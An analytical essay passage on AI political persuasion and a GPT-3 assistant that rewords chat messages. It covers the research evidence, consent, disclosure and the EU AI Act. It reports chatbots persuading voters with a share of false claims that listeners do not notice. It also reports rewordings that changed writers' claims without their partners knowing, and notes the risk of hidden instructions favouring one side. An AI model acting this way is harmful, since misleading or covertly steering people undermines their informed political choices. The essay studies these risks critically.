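In the earlier example, the chatbot gave the woman twenty reasons. It is reasonable to expect about four of them to be false at the study's average error rate, or between three and eight over Argyle's range. Multiplying the twenty claims by 0.3 points each gives 6 points, but that figure does not predict how the message would affect her.

The 0.3 comes from comparing instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned to the models, such as arguing with evidence, telling stories or appealing to moral values. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce bigger shifts, but they changed much else too, such as the tone and the kind of argument. Nobody randomly added claims to a fixed message. The correlation is also much less certain than the slope suggests, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99.

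Multiplying the 0.3 points per claim by the number of claims also doesn't give the total effect. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which would account for 1.7 of the 9.4 points by which people moved. At most, the 0.3 figure describes the difference in effect between a message with more claims and one with fewer.

The effect per claim may also fall as the number of claims grows. In the 2026 experiments, slowing and shortening the AI's replies cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim removed, a little over half the earlier figure, but some of the reduction may be due to the change in speed and length rather than the number of claims.

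Chen and colleagues add to the doubt, since they used the same instruction to argue with information and found no overall gain in persuasion. Claude became somewhat more persuasive, while GPT-5's effect fell from about 20 points to 11. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was associated with larger shifts, although this is also a correlation.

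### Whether informative persuasion is good for voters

Tom Stafford accepts that LLMs persuade and calls it "a good thing" in the full title of *Language models are persuasive* (2025). The case for that view is strong, and much of it follows from Argyle's own ideal. If voters should change their minds when they meet better evidence, a machine that changes minds by supplying evidence should be welcome. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) add that AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise meet, much of which is already selective or misleading. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders. Cheap advocacy could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

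But the case depends on the evidence being true, and listeners are poor judges of that. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". People felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. This supports Argyle's worry more directly than anything in the two studies she assessed, because it means voters cannot be relied on to filter out errors themselves.

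Accuracy would not be enough for Argyle's ideal either, because a campaign's chatbot argues for only one position. The woman in the example could hear twenty true reasons against stricter gun laws and none for them. She would know more but still be poorly prepared to decide. Talking to a rival campaign's chatbot as well might correct this, but better-funded campaigns would presumably reach her more often.

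### Whether anyone would sit through it

Participants in the experiments were paid to discuss politics with an AI. In the 2026 study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long, which Hackenburg and colleagues described in 2025 as perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so its effect on people who encounter it in everyday life is uncertain.

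The effects also shrink over time. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the shift remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of nearly 2 points from a single conversation could still matter in a close election if enough people had one.

AI persuasion appeals to campaigns partly because of its low cost. The canvassers in the 2026 study earned £140 an hour, and Argyle's group describes an LLM as "extremely cost-efficient" for running persuasion experiments. But a campaign would also have to pay to get voters into the chat, which could easily cost more than the AI. None of these experiments tracked actual votes, so they cannot be used to estimate the cost of changing one.

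The objection about attention is much weaker for the general-purpose assistants that hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, sometimes about politics. Chen and colleagues worry about what would happen if someone with bad intentions gained control of a system that people trust for political information. That person would not have to lure users into a conversation or hold their attention for 14 minutes, because users would keep coming back with their own questions.

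## Voice, consent, disclosure and the rules for AI in political talk

Readers may not know that an AI has edited the messages they receive, so they can't avoid it as easily as they can stop talking to a persuasive chatbot they distrust. The 2023 rephrasing assistant is a useful test case because it was about as benign as such a tool can be. It took no side on gun policy, and its users could refuse every suggestion. It still raises the questions of whether the messages expressed what their senders thought, and whether the people reading them knew about the AI or had agreed to it. Argyle's solo commentary in *Science* does not discuss consent or labelling. The statements about the assistant quoted below come from her whole research group.

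### Whose words they are

Argyle and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had changed what people's messages were about as well as their tone. They used software to sort messages into topics, such as background checks, school safety and mental health. Then they compared the mix of topics in untouched messages, in the originals that the assistant intercepted, and in the rewordings. The mixes were almost identical (chi-squared 0.150, N = 871, p = 1.00).

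This rules out a crude failure, such as GPT-3 steering everyone towards a few bland subjects. It is much weaker evidence that the rewordings preserved people's meaning. Messages for and against background checks belong to the same topic, so a rewording could reverse someone's claim and still pass the test.

Some of the sample rewordings in the preprint change the writer's claim. In one, the original message says that "mentally unstable people are usually stable enough to get a gun". GPT-3's version first has the writer agree that mentally unstable people shouldn't have guns, then makes the original point about "mentally stable people" instead, which is close to a truism. In the pop-up window that Argyle and colleagues use as an illustration, "Guns are a stain on democracy" becomes a different and much milder opinion, a wish to "keep guns out of the hands of people who shouldn't have them".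 The researchers had told GPT-3 to preserve the writer's intent, so these are lapses, though a few samples can't show how common they were. Newer models would probably make fewer of them. But users edited only nine suggestions in the whole experiment, and otherwise accepted GPT-3's wording as it stood or kept their own.

Style changed too, as the researchers intended. They compared 899 original messages with the rewordings that replaced them, and the rewordings scored higher on all five features measured: positive emotion, hedges (such as "I think"), the first person singular, agreement, and acknowledgement of the other person.

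Softer wording can also weaken an argument. The researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to teach it the polite style. In one, a supporter of gun control asks an opponent, "are you willing to make innocent children pay the price for your gun?" The polite version is "I'm not willing to make innocent children pay the price for gun ownership." The opponent would have to answer the original challenge, but he doesn't have to answer the polite version.

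None of this settles whether such tools cause homogenisation, the narrowing of differences in how people write or what they say when many use the same AI. The group measured averages, but homogenisation is a fall in spread, and spread can rise or fall when an average rises. Each of the five scores recorded only whether a message had the feature. For a yes-or-no feature with share p, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewording raised the share of messages containing a hedge from 50% to 90%. The variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, and messages would become more alike because nearly all of them would hedge. If the share rose from 20% to 50% instead, the variance would rise from 0.16 to 0.25 and messages would become less alike.

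The experiment also involved too little AI rewriting to show much about the effects on a whole public. AI suggestions replaced 899 messages, about one in twelve of the 10,695 messages longer than four words reported in the preprint. If most political messages passed through one company's model, people might sound far more uniform, especially if every suggestion came from the same three templates, as in this experiment. Or people might use different models and adjust them to their own way of writing. Testing this would require comparing the range of styles and opinions among people with and without an assistant, over months and on many issues.

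*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner, Argyle and colleagues, 2025) is indirectly relevant here. It examines alignment, the further training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and avoid offensive output. The researchers compared aligned and unaligned versions of six open models with human survey respondents and found that alignment predictably changes the attitudes a model simulates. The choice of model may therefore affect which voices an AI tool can reproduce faithfully. But simulating a survey answer is a different task from rewording a message someone has already written, so the result is only a reason to check whether alignment affects rewording too.

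Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which adding LLMs to mixed-gender groups of Afghan citizens improved the range of ideas women contributed. They also warn that LLMs tend to produce caricatures of social groups unless users prompt them carefully. An assistant that encouraged quiet participants to contribute would give them more of a voice than one that only polished their sentences, provided it didn't substitute stereotypes for their own views.

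### What the partner agreed to

In the preprint, Argyle and colleagues write that they obtained their results "while not impinging on human agency". They reason that users always had the final say over what they sent. This is a good argument when applied to the person with the assistant. In the earlier example, the woman who wants stricter gun laws wrote her own message before she saw any alternatives, and she chose everything that went out under her name.

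The man at the other end had no such choice, although the assistant affected his experience more than hers. On the question of whether people felt heard and understood, partners averaged 68 out of 100, compared with 64 for users and 63 for people in unassisted chats. (These figures include everyone, however short their chat.)

The consent form told all participants that some of them might receive suggestions about their messages, but it did not mention AI. The woman then saw a tutorial, which didn't mention AI either, although one of its practice messages read "I'm not actually your chat person (or a person at all)". Partners did not see the tutorial. So the man could have known that some participants might receive suggestions, but not that a machine wrote them or that the woman was using them.

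Not telling partners everything is defensible as research practice. Brigham Young University's ethics board approved the study, participants could quit at any point, and full disclosure might have changed the reactions the researchers wanted to measure. A commercial platform could not justify withholding the same information on these grounds.

One could argue that people have always had help with their words. Politicians use speechwriters, and a friend may talk someone out of sending an angry letter, but the sender still chooses the message and stands behind it. That is a fair point about the woman's opinions, but restatement and validation are different. When the man reads "I hear what you're saying", he takes it as evidence that she read his message and took it in. With the assistant, GPT-3 did the reading. The woman may have done it too, and the rise in her own democratic reciprocity suggests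 that some users did, but the man can no longer be sure of it from the sentence alone.

The group also reports that the tool improved conversations without manipulating people's views, but this claim covers only their views on gun policy. The partners' attitude towards their opponents did change, which was the tool's purpose, and they didn't know what had helped to change it. This falls well short of manipulation, since a human approved each message and the consent form gave a general warning. It is better described as incomplete consent, though that is an inference and not the group's description.

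A platform could fix this by asking both people before switching the assistant on. Fewer people would then use it, and those who agree to have their political arguments softened are probably not the ones who most need it.

### Whether feeling understood survives a label

Argyle and colleagues suggest that the benefit may occur only for people who don't know GPT-3 is involved in the chat, which could explain why users of the assistant did not rate their conversations any higher. They call for transparency in any large-scale use.

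Their design can't test the suggestion because it never separated knowing about the AI from receiving reworded messages. Users saw GPT-3's alternatives but received no reworded messages, while partners received reworded messages but saw no sign of GPT-3. A test would need some partners to read the same messages with a note saying that AI suggested the wording.

The nearest evidence is discouraging. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a supportive reply and who the recipient believed had written it. AI's replies made people feel more heard than human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In the gun-policy chats, by contrast, a person chose each message and may have meant it, so a label such as "written with AI help" might do less harm than "written by AI", though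 how much less is unknown.

People are also wary of AI in deliberation before they have tried it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch gave 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of online deliberation in which either AI or humans handled tasks such as moderation. People were less willing to take part in the AI version and expected its discussion to be worse. This "AI penalty" was smaller among those who thought AI benefits society, so openly labelled tools might attract an unrepresentative group of enthusiasts. But respondents judged only a description, and some might change their minds after a good conversation.

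Voters who distrust AI do not reliably punish parties that misuse it either. The same researchers and Alexander Wuttke surveyed and ran experiments with 7,635 Americans for *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (2024). Respondents viewed AI in campaigning mostly negatively, including its use to reach voters, and objected most to deception. But learning that a party had used AI deceptively barely reduced how much they liked that party.

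An AI label seems to matter less when the AI contributes arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) addresses the perspectives that are missing from political debates because people choose whether to take part, a gap that moderators can't fully fill. Its ArgumentBot looks for missing arguments and adds them. The range of arguments grew even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever thought of it, unlike an acknowledgement, which is worth much less if nobody has listened.

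If that is right, disclosure may do more to weaken a tool that helps people feel understood than one that floods them with claims. Participants in the election experiments knew that they were talking to a persuasive AI, and many moved towards its candidate anyway. This difference is not a good reason to hide the assistant, because any benefit that depends on people not knowing about it will probably shrink once everyone suspects that polite messages come from a machine.

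### Designing AI and institutions together

Argyle has addressed governance more broadly in a review with 22 co-authors, which first circulated as a preprint in 2024. In the published version, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2025) ask how AI could harm or help democracy and sort its effects into three kinds.

- Epistemic impacts concern citizens' ability to make informed choices. A slight political bias in an LLM could matter if millions of people ask it about current affairs. On the other hand, LLMs could check facts or help people find common ground.
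- Material impacts concern the machinery of elections and government. The preprint's examples include a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary, and software that activists used to challenge voter registrations in bulk. AI could also help officials explain policies and citizens claim their rights.
- Foundational impacts concern the principles that democracy rests on, such as accountability. Officials could blame a machine for a bad decision, much as one airline tried to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. AI could also strengthen those principles by giving citizens more say in policy.

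The review presents the rephrasing assistant as an epistemic opportunity. The assistant could also have foundational effects (again an inference) if people came to doubt the sincerity of anyone who sounded respectful.

Summerfield and colleagues conclude that societies should design AI and democratic institutions to suit each other, which is sensible but very general. For the assistant, its instructions would be a good place to start. A few lines instructed GPT-3 to soften "very strong" language. Whoever controls those lines decides what is too strong, and could favour one side by adding a line that neither the user nor their partner would ever see. Safer model behaviour would not by itself solve that problem. A platform could publish the instructions, let outsiders test them, and give users of all parties a say in changing them.

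The review leaves more room than some philosophers do for AI to take part in making decisions. It describes the idea of holding an "election" on every decision, with AI agents voting on behalf of the people affected, and mentions a successful pilot in food allocation. It also calls using AI as a human proxy in high-stakes settings controversial. Lazar and Manuali would rule out such proxies for democratic decisions.

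They give two main reasons. First, some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce, so automating them destroys part of that value. Second, people who disagree deeply and hold unequal power need procedures that are fair and transparent enough for the losers to accept. An LLM that summarises citizens' opinions or predicts their votes might be accurate and still fail on both counts. Even if a model correctly predicted how the woman in the gun-policy example would vote, she would have lost her chance to reconsider or to refuse to take part.

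The second reason does not apply to the chat assistant, which makes no decisions, but the first might. Listening to an opponent is arguably something citizens owe each other for its own sake, and restating his point is a large part of listening. Lazar and Manuali accept LLMs in the informal public sphere, but an assistant that asked the woman to restate the man's point herself, and then told her what she had missed, would fit their reasoning better than one that restated it for her.

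### What EU law would require

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after the experiment. Argyle's group does not compare the Act with the assistant in its 2023 papers. The comparison is an inference from the text of the law.

The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The assistant clearly falls outside the ban. A campaign's chatbot that openly argued its case and got a fifth of its facts wrong would probably fall outside it too, unless the campaign had set out to deceive people and significant harm was likely.

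The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its disclosure duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless it is obvious. This would help the woman, who sees GPT-3's suggestions, and anyone who talks to a campaign's chatbot. It would not obviously help the man, because he is interacting with another person.

Another duty requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply. The duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the meaning of what a user wrote. Whether the assistant qualifies would depend on how faithful its rewordings are. The topic analysis would support an exemption, but the sample that turned "unstable" people into "stable" ones would weaken the case. Summerfield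 and colleagues also note that people can easily get round many current watermarking techniques.

The Act also requires visible disclosure of some AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule would not cover a private chat. A European version of the assistant could therefore probably comply with the Act even if the partner, who felt the largest effect, saw no notice.

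Campaign chatbots may face stricter rules because the Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Such systems are subject to duties on risk management, accuracy and human oversight, among other things, though the Commission has proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest. The duties address Argyle's concern more directly than any label would. In her commentary, she calls decisions based on fabricated information "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

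The rephrasing assistant would fall outside that category, although it can also pass on false information. If it rephrases users' messages faithfully, it will make their mistakes sound more reasonable too. In another of the researchers' examples, an opponent of gun control says that gun ownership already requires registration, which is untrue in most US states. The polite version keeps the claim and begins "You probably didn't know".
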